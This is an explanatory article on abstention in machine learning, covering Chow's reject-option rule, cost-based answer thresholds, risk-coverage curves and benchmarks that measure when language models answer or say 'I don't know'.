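# Abstention in machine learning: from classifiers with a reject option to language models trained to say "I don't know"

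## What abstention is and how it is counted

In machine learning, abstention means declining to answer. A machine that reads the digits on bank checks abstains when it routes a smudged check to a clerk. A language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, abstains when it replies "I don't know". The engineers who built the early reading machines called this rejection, and many papers still use the term "reject option" for a classifier's ability to abstain. A system that abstains when it would probably have been wrong makes fewer errors, but it also answers fewer questions and nearly always declines some that it would have got right.

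### Counting the outcomes

Suppose a system receives 100 questions. It answers 60 correctly and 20 wrongly, and it declines the other 20. Its accuracy over all questions is 60%. Its coverage, the share of questions it answers, is 80%. Its selective risk, the error rate among the questions it answers, is 20 out of 80, or 25%.

None of these figures is much use alone. Accuracy over all questions counts abstentions as errors, so it would still be 60% if the system had guessed at the remaining 20 questions and missed every one. Selective risk ignores abstentions, and El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010) point out in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification* that a classifier can trivially achieve zero risk by rejecting every input. Selective risk therefore means little without the corresponding coverage. "Risk" is also slightly broader than "error rate". *Optimal strategies for reject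 option classifiers* (2021) defines it as the expected loss from misclassification on accepted predictions, which equals the error rate on those predictions when every error has a loss of 1.

Real systems differ widely on these measures. SimpleQA is a set of short factual questions that OpenAI published in 2024, and its graders mark each reply as correct, incorrect or not attempted. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) reprints the results for models from 2024. The last two columns below are calculated from the other three, using the arithmetic just given.

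| Model | Correct | Wrong | Declined | Coverage | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 42.7% | 48.1% | 9.2% | 90.8% | 53.0% |
| GPT-4o | 38.2% | 60.8% | 1.0% | 99.0% | 61.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 28.9% | 36.1% | 35.0% | 65.0% | 55.5% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 5.1% | 19.6% | 75.3% | 24.7% | 79.4% |

GPT-4o gave more right answers than Claude 3.5 Sonnet but also far more wrong ones, so which did better depends on how heavily wrong answers are penalized. Claude 3 Haiku declined three quarters of the questions and still got most of the ones it answered wrong, which shows that low coverage does not guarantee low selective risk. These models are long out of date, and their figures are used here only to illustrate how the counts work.

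### Needless refusals

The 20 abstentions in the example are of two kinds. Some are errors avoided, where the system would have answered incorrectly. The rest are needless refusals, which many papers call over-refusals, where it would have answered correctly. C. K. Chow, the engineer who founded the theory of abstention, described both kinds in 1970. He observed that the option to reject turns potential errors into rejections, but does the same to some would-be correct recognitions, and that the exchange of errors for rejections is seldom one for one.

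To tell the two kinds apart, one has to make the system answer the questions it declined, because the counts 60, 20 and 20 don't distinguish them. Suppose it gets 8 of the 20 declined questions right and 12 wrong. Its forced accuracy is then 68%, and abstaining has removed 12 errors and 8 correct answers. This is better than chance, since a system with the same forced accuracy that declined 20 questions at random would lose about 14 correct answers. If the system instead gets 18 of the declined questions right and 2 wrong, it has given up 18 correct answers to avoid 2 errors, yet its coverage, selective risk and accuracy over all questions are the same as in the first case.

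If a classifier computes a prediction for every input, this check only requires looking at the predictions it withheld. A language model that writes "I don't know" gives no answer to check. *Can LLMs Refuse Questions They Do Not Know?* (Pan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) therefore runs each model twice. In the first pass, the model may answer or refuse. In the second, it gets only the questions it refused, with instructions that no longer allow refusal.

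The result is an estimate, because a language model's output is partly random, so another run might give a different answer, and the changed instructions may also affect what the model writes. Lucky guesses also add to the count of needless abstentions. On a multiple-choice test with four options, a model guessing at random on the 20 declined questions would get about 5 right, and those 5 abstentions would count as needless under the definition.

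Some published measures don't use the forced answers. *Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2024), a survey of abstention in language models, lists an "over-conservativeness score" that counts every abstention on an answerable question. In the example, this score is 20%, but the forced answers revealed only 8 needless refusals in 100 questions. The difference matters whenever a paper reports that a training method made a model refuse too much, because the score also counts justified abstentions.

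### Classifiers and confidence scores

A classifier assigns each input to one of a fixed list of classes, such as one of ten digits for a scanned mark or one of a thousand kinds of object for a photograph. Most classifiers also produce a probability for every class. Given a blurred mark, a digit classifier might give "4" a probability of 0.55 and "9" a probability of 0.40, and spread the remaining 0.05 over the other digits. Without a reject option, it reports "4" because that digit has the highest probability.

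Letting a classifier abstain requires a confidence score, a number that ranks inputs by how likely the classifier's answer is to be right. The largest class probability is a common choice. The designer then sets a threshold and withholds every prediction whose score falls below it. Chow's 1957 paper on reading printed characters, reprinted in Agrawala's *Machine Recognition of Patterns* (1977), mentions another rule, which is to reject whenever the second-highest output exceeds a set fraction of the highest. For the blurred mark, whose top two outputs are 0.55 and 0.40, that rule would reject at any fraction below about 0.73. A confidence score only has to rank the inputs correctly, so a system can abstain well even if answers scored 0.55 are not right 55% of the time, provided the designer takes that into account when setting the threshold.

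El-Yaniv and Wiener gave this arrangement its usual formal statement. A selective classifier is a pair (f, g), in which f is an ordinary classifier and g is a selection function with values between 0 and 1. For an input x, the system outputs f(x) with probability g(x) and otherwise rejects. In most applications g is simply 0 or 1. Coverage is the average value of g over the inputs,

Φ(f, g) = E[g(X)],

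and the risk is the average loss on accepted inputs,

R(f, g) = E[ℓ(f(X), Y) · g(X)] / Φ(f, g),

where Y is the true class and ℓ is the loss, 1 for an error and 0 for a correct answer. With the 100 questions, Φ is 0.80, the numerator of R is 0.20, and R is 0.25 as before.

Some inputs that a classifier should decline still get a high class probability. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes ambiguity rejection from novelty rejection. Ambiguity arises when the classifier cannot recover the right relation between input and class, for instance because the classes overlap, as with a mark that could be a 4 or a 9. Novelty arises when the input is unlike anything in the training data. A digit reader given the letter B must still divide its probability among ten digits, and it may well put 0.9 on "8". Designers therefore often handle novelty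 with a separate filter that compares each input with the training data before passing it to the classifier.

### How a language model is trained

A language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time instead of choosing from a fixed list of answers. At each step, it computes a probability for every possible next token. It can write "I don't know" like any other text, so a single model can both answer and decline. Developers can also add an outside selection rule, as with a classifier, but choosing a confidence score is harder because token probabilities measure how likely a particular wording is. The same fact can be worded in many ways, and a fluent falsehood can have a high probability.

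Training usually goes through three stages, and later work on abstention intervenes mostly in the last two.

In pretraining, the first stage of training, the model learns to predict the next token across a very large amount of text and picks up most of its factual knowledge. Wen and colleagues found no research on abstention at this stage.

In supervised fine-tuning, developers train a pretrained model on prompts paired with the responses they want, which makes those responses more probable. This is how the model learns to follow instructions. Developers can also use it to teach abstention by writing "I don't know" as the wanted response.

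In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own responses instead of learning to copy examples. A reward function scores each response, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. The score may reflect human preferences or, for questions with a known answer, an automatic check. Whoever designs the reward also has to decide what score an abstention gets.

### Reasons to say "I don't know"

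The simplest reason to abstain is that the model lacks the fact. Somebody could look up the answer, but the model did not learn it reliably during training. This includes questions about events after training ended.

Other questions have no answer that anyone could look up. Some rest on a false premise, and *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) gives the example "Do leopards with wings fly faster than birds?" Others are open scientific problems, which have no agreed answer yet, or questions of taste, which have no single answer.

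A question may also be underspecified. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025), a large test of abstention, gives the example of a dog owner who asks how much prednisone to give at a prescribed 5 milligrams per kilogram, but doesn't mention the dog's weight. Knowing the weight would make this simple multiplication, whereas no added detail would settle a question that nobody can answer. Sometimes the missing piece is what the asker intends. In either case, the useful reply is to ask for the missing piece rather than just say "I don't know".

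*Answering the Wrong Question* (2026) proposes that a model that answers any of these questions when it should have abstained has answered a different question from the one the user asked. This account fits the dog example well, since a model that names a dose must have assumed a weight. It fits missing facts less well, because a model that gives the wrong birth year for a minor painter seems to have understood the question.

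How an abstention is counted depends on the reason for it. A refusal can be needless only if the question has a correct answer. When a question has no answer, every abstention is right and every definite answer is an error, so a system that always abstained would get a perfect score on a test made up only of such questions. Tests therefore need answerable questions as well. *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026) uses two versions of each multiple-choice question, one with the right answer among the options and one with a wrong option in its place. Both versions include an option to abstain. Choosing an answer when the right one is absent is a "false commitment", and abstaining when it is present is a "false abstention". A false abstention is not always a needless refusal, because the model might have picked a wrong option if it had been forced to choose.

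Counting abstentions also requires deciding which replies qualify. Kirichenko and colleagues include any reply that doesn't directly answer the question, such as one that expresses uncertainty or answers only part of it. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention* includes a reply that corrects a false premise in the question and then answers the corrected version. Wen and colleagues exclude replies that merely reframe the question, so they might classify that reply differently. They treat "I can't answer, but I suppose it might be..." as a partial abstention, which a scheme with only three outcomes has to count as one of the three.

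Sorting replies into abstentions and answers adds error. *AbstentionBench* uses a second language model for this, and the model's labels matched human labels on 88% of a sample. At that rate it misclassifies about 12 replies in every 100, enough to hide a small difference between two systems.

Models also refuse requests because an answer could do harm, regardless of whether they could answer correctly. A separate literature covers these refusals.

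### Chronology

- **1957.** Chow derives the best possible rule for a character reader that may reject.
- **1970.** Chow works out how the error rate and the rejection rate depend on each other.
- **2010.** El-Yaniv and Wiener introduce the name "selective classification" and study which combinations of risk and coverage a learning system can achieve.
- **2017.** *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* brings the reject option to deep image classifiers.
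- **2020.** Kamath and colleagues train a separate model to decide when a question-answering system should abstain.
- **2023.** Yang and colleagues fine-tune language models on data in which "I don't know" replaces wrong or uncertain responses. The method called R-Tuning appears the same year.
- **2025 and 2026.** Several groups train language models by reinforcement learning with a penalty for wrong answers, an idea with at least one forerunner in 2024. Others put the scoring rule into the question itself, as *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) does.

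## When it pays to answer: the threshold set by the costs of errors and refusals

Abstaining prevents some errors but also withholds some answers that would have been correct, so whether it is worthwhile depends on how bad each outcome is. In *An optimum character recognition system using decision functions*, Chow (1957) applied statistical decision theory to this problem. He assigned a weight to each consequence of a reading machine's decisions and looked for the rule that minimizes the expected total.

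### Chow's rule

Let a correct answer cost nothing, an error cost 1 and a rejection cost d, somewhere between 0 and 1. Given an input x, the classifier can name a class or reject. If it names class y, it is wrong with probability 1 − P(y | x), where P(y | x) is the true probability of class y for that input. Since an error costs 1, this is also its expected loss. The best class to name is therefore the most probable one. Call its probability q. Answering has an expected loss of 1 − q, and rejecting costs d regardless of the true class, so the classifier should reject when

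1 − q > d, that is, when q < 1 − d.

If the two sides are equal, either choice will do. The decision on one input doesn't change the loss on any other, so a classifier that always makes the choice with the lower expected loss has the lowest possible average loss.

The blurred mark from the previous section is a "4" with probability 0.55 and a "9" with probability 0.40. If an error has a loss of 1, answering "4" has an expected loss of 0.45. The machine should therefore send the mark to a clerk if the clerk's time costs a fifth as much as an error, but answer if it costs half as much. This decision doesn't depend on the 0.40 probability of a "9". If the remaining 0.45 were spread evenly over the other nine digits, the chance of error would be the same, although a rule that compares the top two outputs would treat the mark differently.

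With two classes, the probability q that the best answer is right is at least 0.5, so rejecting is never better than answering once the rejection cost d exceeds 0.5. With ten digits, q can be as low as 0.1, so rejecting can be better for any d below 0.9. For an open-ended question to a language model, q has no such minimum, because the model's best answer may have almost no chance of being right.

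Bartlett and Wegkamp (2008), in *Classification with a Reject Option using a Hinge Loss*, stress that the designer has to know d beforehand. In medicine, they suggest, it would come from the price of additional tests and perhaps from delays in treatment. They also interpret d as the highest tolerable probability of error on a single input. A hospital that can't quantify the harm of a delayed diagnosis may still be able to rule out automatic diagnoses with more than a 5% chance of being wrong, which means setting d = 0.05.

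### From losses to points

Tests of language models usually award points instead of counting losses. Suppose a correct answer earns 1, an abstention earns 0 and a wrong answer loses λ, the error penalty. An answer that is right with probability q then has an average score of

q − λ(1 − q).

This is above zero, the score for abstaining, when

q > λ/(1 + λ).

The right-hand side is the answer threshold t, which is Chow's threshold in other units. Replacing a rejection with a correct answer reduces the loss by d, and replacing it with an error increases the loss by 1 − d. The penalty λ is the ratio of the increase to the reduction, so λ = (1 − d)/d and d = 1/(1 + λ).

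Some researchers choose the threshold first and work out the points from it. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) gives 1 − τ points for a correct answer, −τ for a wrong one and 0 for an abstention, so answering is worthwhile whenever q exceeds τ. At τ = 0.85, a correct answer earns 0.15 and a mistake loses 0.85. Dividing both by 0.15 gives the usual form, with λ about 5.7.

The last column below shows what happens to an answer that has a 60% chance of being right.

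| Error penalty (λ) | Equivalent rejection cost (d) | Answer threshold (t) | Average score for answering at q = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | +0.6 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | +0.2 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.75 | −0.6 |
| 9 | 0.1 | 0.9 | −3.0 |

The first row is plain accuracy, which penalizes a wrong answer no more than an abstention. Any chance of being right therefore makes answering the better choice, so a system meant to maximize accuracy should guess at every question, even if it can identify which of its answers are likely to be wrong.

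The average score can also be written as (1 + λ)(q − t), so a bad decision about whether to answer loses few points when q is near the threshold t and more as q moves away from it. At λ = 9, answering a question with q = 0.85 loses half a point on average, while answering one with q = 0.5 loses 4 points. A designer who is slightly wrong about λ will therefore make the wrong choice mostly on questions where the choice matters least, though the small losses add up if many questions lie close to the threshold.

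Which model ranks higher on the SimpleQA figures in the previous section depends on the penalty λ. Per 100 questions, GPT-4o scores 38.2 − 60.8λ and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 28.9 − 36.1λ. The two are equal at λ ≈ 0.38, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet is ahead at any higher penalty. At λ = 1, all four models in that table have negative scores, so a program that replied "I don't know" to every question would have scored higher. Each model presumably had better than even odds of being right on some questions, and would have done better still by answering only those.

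### A separate price for needless refusals

Under the scoring so far, an abstention earns 0 whether or not the system would have been right. A needless refusal therefore gives up the point that a correct answer would have earned, and the threshold already accounts for this.

Sometimes the harm goes further. A user who gets "I don't know" in reply to an easy question may stop consulting the system, or may go without information that would have helped. Suppose that declining a question the system would have got right costs a further r points. The new threshold doesn't need a published result, since it follows from the same comparison as before. A refusal is needless with probability q, so declining now scores −rq on average, and answering is better when

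q − λ(1 − q) > −rq.

Collecting the terms in q gives q(1 + λ + r) > λ, or

q > λ/(1 + λ + r).

With λ = 4 and r = 0, the threshold is 4/5, or 0.8. With r = 3, it falls to 4/8, or 0.5, because a needless refusal and a wrong answer now lose the same number of points. A needless refusal scores 4 points less than a correct answer would have (the lost point plus the 3-point penalty), and a wrong answer scores 4 points less than a refusal would have. The system should therefore answer whenever it is more likely right than wrong.

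The value of r should include only harm beyond the lost point, because the threshold of 0.8 already accounts for that point. It is easy to count the point twice by setting r = 1 to represent "the user didn't get the answer", which lowers the threshold to 0.67.

Many practical drawbacks of refusing apply whether or not the refusal was needless. For example, a clerk takes as long to read a mark that the machine would have misread as one that it would have read correctly. If every abstention loses c points, the threshold becomes (λ − c)/(1 + λ). At λ = 4, a flat penalty of c = 1.5 gives a threshold of 0.5, the same as a penalty of r = 3 on needless refusals alone. A flat penalty of λ or more lowers the threshold to zero, because even a certain error is then no worse than a refusal. A penalty on needless refusals alone never lowers it to zero, because the system should still decline a question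 that it is sure to get wrong, however high r is.

Lei, Yang and colleagues (2026) use something between the two in *UtilityBench*, a test that assigns a separate penalty to each possible error. A refusal loses C_R points if the question has an answer, even if the model would have got it wrong, and earns 1 point if the question has none. They reason that a user refused an available answer will take the question to customer support or another system, which uses up somebody's resources. For an answerable question where an error loses L points, they prove that a model should answer when its chance of being right is at least (L − C_R)/(1 + L). Their main results set C_R to 2, which lowers the threshold from 0.9 to 0.7 at L = 9. If L is 2 or less, the model should answer even if it is purely guessing.

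That formula assumes the model knows that the question is answerable. If the model instead assigns this a probability of a, refusing has an average score of (1 − a) − aC_R, and the same algebra gives a threshold of 1 − a(1 + C_R)/(1 + L). With L = 9, C_R = 2 and a = 0.8, the threshold rises from 0.7 to 0.76, so doubt about whether the question has an answer is a further reason for caution, in addition to doubt about what the answer is.

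### Costs that differ between errors, questions and users

Chow's rule with a single d treats every error alike, but in a medical test, missing a disease is usually worse than raising a false alarm. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* sets out the general version of the rule, which lets different errors have different losses. The classifier finds the answer with the smallest expected loss, which may not be the most probable answer, and rejects if that loss exceeds the cost of rejecting.

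Tortorella (2000) worked through such a case in *An Optimal Reject Rule for Binary Classifiers*. He trained a small neural network to diagnose diabetes from a public dataset of 768 women, 268 of whom had the disease, and tried seven combinations of costs. Rejecting cost 12.5 in all seven. The four combinations below differ only in the costs of the two errors; in each, a correct "healthy" earned 25 and a correct "diabetes" earned 50. The third column applies the general rule to the true probability of diabetes, p.

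| Cost of a missed case | Cost of a false alarm | Reject when p is between | Average utility without rejecting | Average utility with rejecting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 25 | never | 17.3 | no rejections |
| 100 | 50 | 0.30 and 0.375 | 9.2 | 5.1 |
| 200 | 100 | 0.17 and 0.58 | −7.2 | −3.9 |
| 400 | 200 | 0.09 and 0.75 | −40.0 | −10.8 |

The second row illustrates how the third column is calculated. Answering "diabetes" is worth 50p − 50(1 − p), which beats −12.5 when p is above 0.375. Answering "healthy" is worth 25(1 − p) − 100p, which beats −12.5 when p is below 0.30. Between the two thresholds, rejecting is best. At p = 0.4 the patient is probably healthy, but "diabetes" is the better answer because the cost of a missed case is so high. In the first row, "diabetes" beats rejecting above 0.17 and "healthy" beats it below 0.5. These ranges overlap, so some answer is always better than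 rejecting. Tortorella's other three combinations had the same error costs as the first row and larger rewards for correct answers, and rejecting was never the best choice in those either.

The last column differs from the figures Tortorella printed because his averages with rejection leave out the proportions of healthy and diabetic women, which his averages without rejection include. The column above includes them, using the rates in his results. With this correction, rejecting helps a great deal when errors are penalized very heavily and seems to hurt slightly in the second row, where he had reported a gain. That small loss may well be noise, since the band in that row is narrow and the test set held only about 77 women. He set his thresholds from the network's measured rates of true and false alarms, not from probabilities, but his method is closely related to Chow's, and *On optimal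 reject rules and ROC curves* (2005) connects the two.

Costs can also change from one question to the next. A wrong drug dose may do far more harm than a wrong release date for a film. Each question then has its own λ and its own threshold, so an answer with an 85% chance of being right might be worth giving to the question about the film but not to the one about the dose. A system with one fixed confidence threshold can't make this distinction, even if its confidence estimates are accurate.

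Lei and colleagues built their test to measure how well language models cope with such differences. It has 15,000 questions, half of them answerable. Other language models judged the questions four at a time, picking the one where a failure would have the most serious consequences and the one where it would have the least serious. A statistical model turned these choices into a cost for each question. The conversion into points is the weak point, because comparisons can show that a dosage error is worse than an algebra error but not how many correct answers one dosage error should cancel out. The threshold depends on that number, so the researchers had to choose the scale themselves. They checked some of the judges' estimates against human annotations.

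Among the 20 models tested, those that solved more problems often had lower utility. GPT-5.6 Sol answered 75% of the answerable questions correctly and Gemini 3.6 Flash 62%, but Gemini 3.6 Flash had the higher utility, 0.82 against 0.73 on a scale from 0 to 1. The published rates imply that Gemini 3.6 Flash declined about 23% of the answerable questions and got 16% wrong, while GPT-5.6 Sol declined about 3% and got 22% wrong. On the questions that called for a refusal, Gemini 3.6 Flash refused 92% of the time and GPT-5.6 Sol 62%.

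Unequal costs probably explain little of the gap. If every error had the same cost L, Gemini 3.6 Flash would have the higher average utility on the whole test at any L above about 0.7. On the answerable half alone, L would have to be about 8. Most of its lead therefore comes from recognizing unanswerable questions, which would also have raised its score on a test with equal costs. But Lei and colleagues report that GPT-5.6 Sol's readiness to answer helped it in subjects where errors had a low cost and hurt it where they had a high cost, as the theory would predict for a model that doesn't adjust its threshold to the cost of errors.

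A wrong answer to the same question can do more harm to one person than to another. A physician who asks about a dose may notice a wrong figure, while a patient may act on it. If the system can't tell who is asking, it has to use one threshold for both. Because the average score q − λ(1 − q) is linear in λ, averaging the penalties and converting the result into a threshold works better than averaging the thresholds. With half the users at λ = 1 and half at λ = 9, the average penalty is 5 and the threshold is 0.83, whereas the average of the two thresholds is 0.7. A few users with very high stakes can raise the threshold a lot. If nine users in ten have λ = 1 and the tenth has λ = 99, the threshold for everybody is about 0.92. These calculations assume that a correct answer is equally valuable to every user.

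A single threshold is a poor compromise in such a case. Most users would lose many answers they would have wanted even at 60% or 70% confidence, and the tenth user would still get answers that are far too risky. The system would do better to infer the stakes from context or let the user state the penalty in the prompt.

### When nobody can name the cost

Often no one can say how the cost of a rejection compares with the cost of an error. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* mentions cases in which the two costs come in different physical units. A designer may find it easier to cap the selective risk, say at 5%, and answer as many questions as the cap allows. Another option is to fix the coverage, perhaps because the clerks can handle only a quarter of the checks, and make as few errors as possible on the rest. Chow's 1957 paper already considered minimizing the error rate at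 a given rejection rate. The 2023 version of *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* credits Pietraszek (2005) with introducing both limits as formal models.

The paper proves that all three problems have solutions of the same form. The classifier chooses the answer with the lowest expected loss, which is the most probable class when all errors have the same loss. It accepts every input whose expected loss, called the conditional risk, is below a threshold and rejects every input above it. It may have to accept some inputs exactly at the threshold at random.

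An exchange argument shows why. Suppose a system accepts some inputs with a 30% chance of error and rejects equally many with a 10% chance. Swapping the two groups lowers the selective risk and keeps coverage the same. A system that minimizes risk at a given coverage has no such swap left, so it must accept inputs in order of risk, safest first. The same holds for a system that maximizes coverage under a cap on risk, because a swap would make room under the cap to accept more inputs. Both systems therefore only need to choose where in the ranking to stop.

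Imagine that the inputs fall into four equally large groups, with error chances of 1%, 5%, 15% and 40%.

| What the designer fixes | Inputs accepted | Coverage | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejection cost of 0.10 | The 1% and 5% groups | 50% | 3% |
| Selective risk of at most 5% | Those two and two fifths of the 15% group | 60% | 5% |
| Coverage of at least 75% | The 1%, 5% and 15% groups | 75% | 7% |

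In the second row, a cap of 5% leads the system to accept inputs that have a 15% chance of error. This is consistent with the cap, which applies to the average, so very safe inputs can offset riskier ones. It could still surprise someone who took "at most 5% errors" as a promise about each answer. That promise corresponds to Bartlett and Wegkamp's second reading of d, and at d = 0.05 the system would reject the whole 15% group.

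The second row also shows why the solution may need randomness. Accepting all of the 15% group would break the cap, but accepting none of it would leave some of the allowance unused, so the solution accepts a random part of the group. This hardly matters in practice, because when risk varies continuously from input to input, almost no inputs lie exactly at the threshold.

The three problems require different knowledge. With a rejection cost, the threshold on conditional risk equals that cost, so the designer doesn't need to know how common easy and hard inputs are. With a cap or a minimum coverage, the threshold depends on the whole mix of inputs, so the designer must estimate it from data, and it goes out of date when the mix changes. Suppose the group with 40% risk grows to half of all inputs and the other three shrink to a sixth each. The system with a rejection cost of 0.10 still accepts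 the same two groups, but its coverage drops to a third. The system that must cover 75% of inputs now has to accept half of the 40% risk group, which raises its selective risk from 7% to 18%.

Setting a cap or a coverage implies a rejection cost. In the second row of the table, the system stops partway through the 15% group, as it could if the rejection cost were 0.15, which corresponds to λ ≈ 5.7. Franc and Prusa derive the explicit relation between the rejection cost and the target risk in *On Discriminative Learning of Prediction Uncertainty*. A designer can use this relation to check a cap that was chosen for being a round number. If the implied penalty for an error looks far too high or low for the application, the cap is probably wrong. A plot of risk against coverage lets a designer make the same check by eye.

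### When the probabilities are only estimates

The argument so far uses the true probability q, but real systems only have estimates of it. Fumera, Roli and Giacinto (2000), in *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability*, showed that Chow's rule can stop being optimal when the estimates contain significant errors, and that changing the threshold may not fix this.

Suppose λ = 4, so that the threshold is 0.8, and suppose a digit reader is overconfident about 4s and underconfident about 9s. It gives one mark a 0.85 probability of being a "4" when the true probability is 0.75, and another a 0.75 probability of being a "9" when the true probability is 0.85. It therefore accepts the first mark and rejects the second, when it should do the opposite. No single threshold can accept the second mark without also accepting the first. With separate thresholds of 0.9 for a "4"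 and 0.7 for a "9", the reader makes the right choice on both.

Fumera and colleagues report a proof that for any rejection rate, some set of class-specific thresholds gives accuracy on accepted inputs at least as high as a single threshold does. This is unsurprising, because setting all the thresholds to the same value gives Chow's rule. The interesting questions are how much higher the accuracy gets and whether a designer can find the right values.

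Their experiment only partly answers the question. They used two classifiers to sort 5,820 pixels from aerial and radar images of farmland near Feltwell, England, into five types, such as potatoes, carrots and bare soil. Class-specific thresholds gave higher accuracy than a single threshold at rejection rates up to 20%. But the researchers chose the thresholds on the same test pixels they used to measure accuracy. Five thresholds can fit the quirks of a particular sample more closely than one can, so part of the advantage might disappear on new images. The experiment shows that the estimates had class-specific errors that the right thresholds could compensate for, but not how well one could find those thresholds in advance.

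Errors in a confidence score do no harm if the score still ranks the inputs correctly and the designer sets the threshold to match. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* calls any score that preserves the order of the conditional risks a "proper uncertainty score", and proves that such a score is enough to construct the best selection rule. The digit reader's errors did harm because they changed the order. Class-specific thresholds correct the order between classes, but not within a class. If the reader were overconfident about 4s in one handwriting style and underconfident about 4s in another, a separate threshold for each digit wouldn't help.

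Errors far from the threshold are harmless too. A system that estimates 0.99 when the truth is 0.95 still makes the right decision at a threshold of 0.8. Bartlett and Wegkamp cite a result by Herbei and Wegkamp (2006) on rules that put estimated probabilities into Chow's formula. How fast such a rule approaches the best possible loss as the training data grow depends on how good the estimates are and how often the true probability lies near one of the cutoffs. Estimation errors therefore do less harm in applications where most inputs are very easy or very hard.

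One way to estimate a language model's chance of being right is to ask it how sure it is, but *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* notes that such stated confidence tends to be too high. If a model puts its chance at 0.9 when it is really 0.7, then at λ = 4 answering appears to gain half a point on average but actually loses half a point. The scoring rule can't fix this by itself because, as *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* points out, it provides an incentive but doesn't ensure that the model knows its true probability of success. When reinforcement learning uses the penalty as a training reward, the model has to learn both when its answers tend to be wrong and how certain it must be to answer under that penalty.

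Researchers can also work backwards from a model's behavior to the threshold it implies. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) does this with multiple-choice questions that include an option to abstain. It fits a curve relating the model's confidence and the question's difficulty to the probability that the model abstains, then finds the confidence at which answering and abstaining are equally likely. If that point were 0.75 and the confidence were accurate, the model would be acting as though it lost 3 points for an error. If the model were overconfident, the same behavior would imply a lower penalty, so the choices alone can't show whether a model is reckless or misjudges its chances of being right.

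For some questions, the exact threshold makes no difference. *Answer or Abstain* (2026) studies yes-or-no questions in the worst case, where the answers a learner has seen may reveal nothing about the ones it hasn't. It proves that at every threshold of 0.5 or more, a learner can achieve the best worst-case guarantee by repeating the answers it saw in training and abstaining on everything else. Intuitively, the learner has only a 50% chance of guessing an unseen answer of this sort correctly, so raising the penalty for errors from 1 to 9 gives it no new reason to abstain. The size of the penalty matters when a system has some evidence for an answer but not enough to be certain.

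## Risk-coverage curves: comparing abstaining systems at every threshold

A classifier with a fixed confidence threshold has one coverage and one selective risk. Two classifiers with different thresholds are hard to compare, because one may have a lower risk only because it answers fewer questions. A risk-coverage curve avoids this problem by plotting selective risk at every coverage. The name comes from El-Yaniv and Wiener, who called the exchange of coverage for accuracy the risk-coverage trade-off.

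### Drawing the curve

To draw the curve, we need the classifier's prediction and confidence score for each input in a test set with known answers. We sort the predictions from most to least confident, accept them one at a time, and compute the selective risk after each. Suppose ten predictions, in that order, are right, right, right, wrong, right, right, wrong, right, wrong and wrong.

| Predictions accepted | Right | Wrong | Coverage | Selective risk |
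|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 0 | 30% | 0% |
| 4 | 3 | 1 | 40% | 25% |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 50% | 20% |
| 6 | 5 | 1 | 60% | 17% |
| 7 | 5 | 2 | 70% | 29% |
| 8 | 6 | 2 | 80% | 25% |
| 9 | 6 | 3 | 90% | 33% |
| 10 | 6 | 4 | 100% | 40% |

As the threshold loosens, the selective risk jumps each time the system accepts a wrong prediction, then falls as it accepts more correct ones. A stricter threshold can therefore raise the risk, as it does here when the number of accepted predictions drops from five to four. With thousands of test inputs, most of these changes become tiny, but one error still moves the curve a lot at low coverage, where the system accepts only a few predictions.

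At 100% coverage, the right-hand end of the curve, the selective risk is the classifier's ordinary error rate, here 40%. The confidence scores affect only the rest of the curve. Scores unrelated to correctness would give a roughly flat line at 40%. Perfect scores would rank all six correct predictions above the four errors, so the risk would stay at zero up to 60% coverage and then rise to 14%, 25%, 33% and 40% with each further prediction accepted. At 80% coverage the real ordering does as well as the perfect one, because both reject two errors.

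The usual single-number summary of the curve is the area under it, or AURC, which averages the selective risk over all the cut-offs. The AURC is about 0.189 for the ten predictions and 0.113 for a perfect ordering of them. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* interprets the area as the expected selective risk at a coverage chosen uniformly at random.

### Choosing a point on the curve

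A deployed system operates at one point on its curve, and the best point depends on the error penalty λ. The table gives total scores for the ten predictions, calculated as in the previous section.

| Predictions accepted | Score at λ = 0.5 | Score at λ = 1.5 | Score at λ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 6 | 4.5 | 3.5 | 2 |
| 8 | 5 | 3 | 0 |
| 10 | 4 | 0 | −6 |

The best number of questions to answer is eight at a penalty of λ = 0.5, six for penalties from 1 to 2, and three at λ = 3. Some cut-offs are never best. Answering seven questions, for example, scores lower than answering six whenever λ is above zero, because the seventh answer is wrong.

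These choices use the answers to the questions being scored. Picking a threshold that works on new inputs is a separate problem.

### The price that a point implies

The same reasoning can be reversed to find the penalty that would justify a chosen point. This is easiest on a different plot, which shows the unconditional error rate against the rejection rate. The unconditional error rate is the number of errors among accepted predictions divided by the number of all inputs, including rejected ones. When eight of the ten predictions are accepted and two of those are wrong, the unconditional error rate is 20%, whereas the selective risk is 25%.

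Rejecting one more prediction removes an error only if that prediction was wrong. As the rejection rate rises, the unconditional error rate therefore falls at a rate equal to the chance that a prediction at the threshold is wrong. Under Chow's rule, that chance equals the rejection cost d, so the curve of unconditional error rate against rejection rate has slope −d at that point.

Hellman and Raviv (1970), in *Probability of Error, Equivocation, and the Chernoff Bound*, write both rates as integrals, from which the slope follows in one step. Let w be the probability that the best answer is right, f(w) its density over all inputs and t the threshold. The rejection rate and the unconditional error rate are

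R(t) = ∫₀ᵗ f(w) dw and E(t) = ∫ₜ¹ (1 − w) f(w) dw.

Raising t by a small amount dt adds f(t) dt to the rejection rate and takes (1 − t) f(t) dt off the error rate. Dividing one change by the other gives

dE/dR = −(1 − t) = −d.

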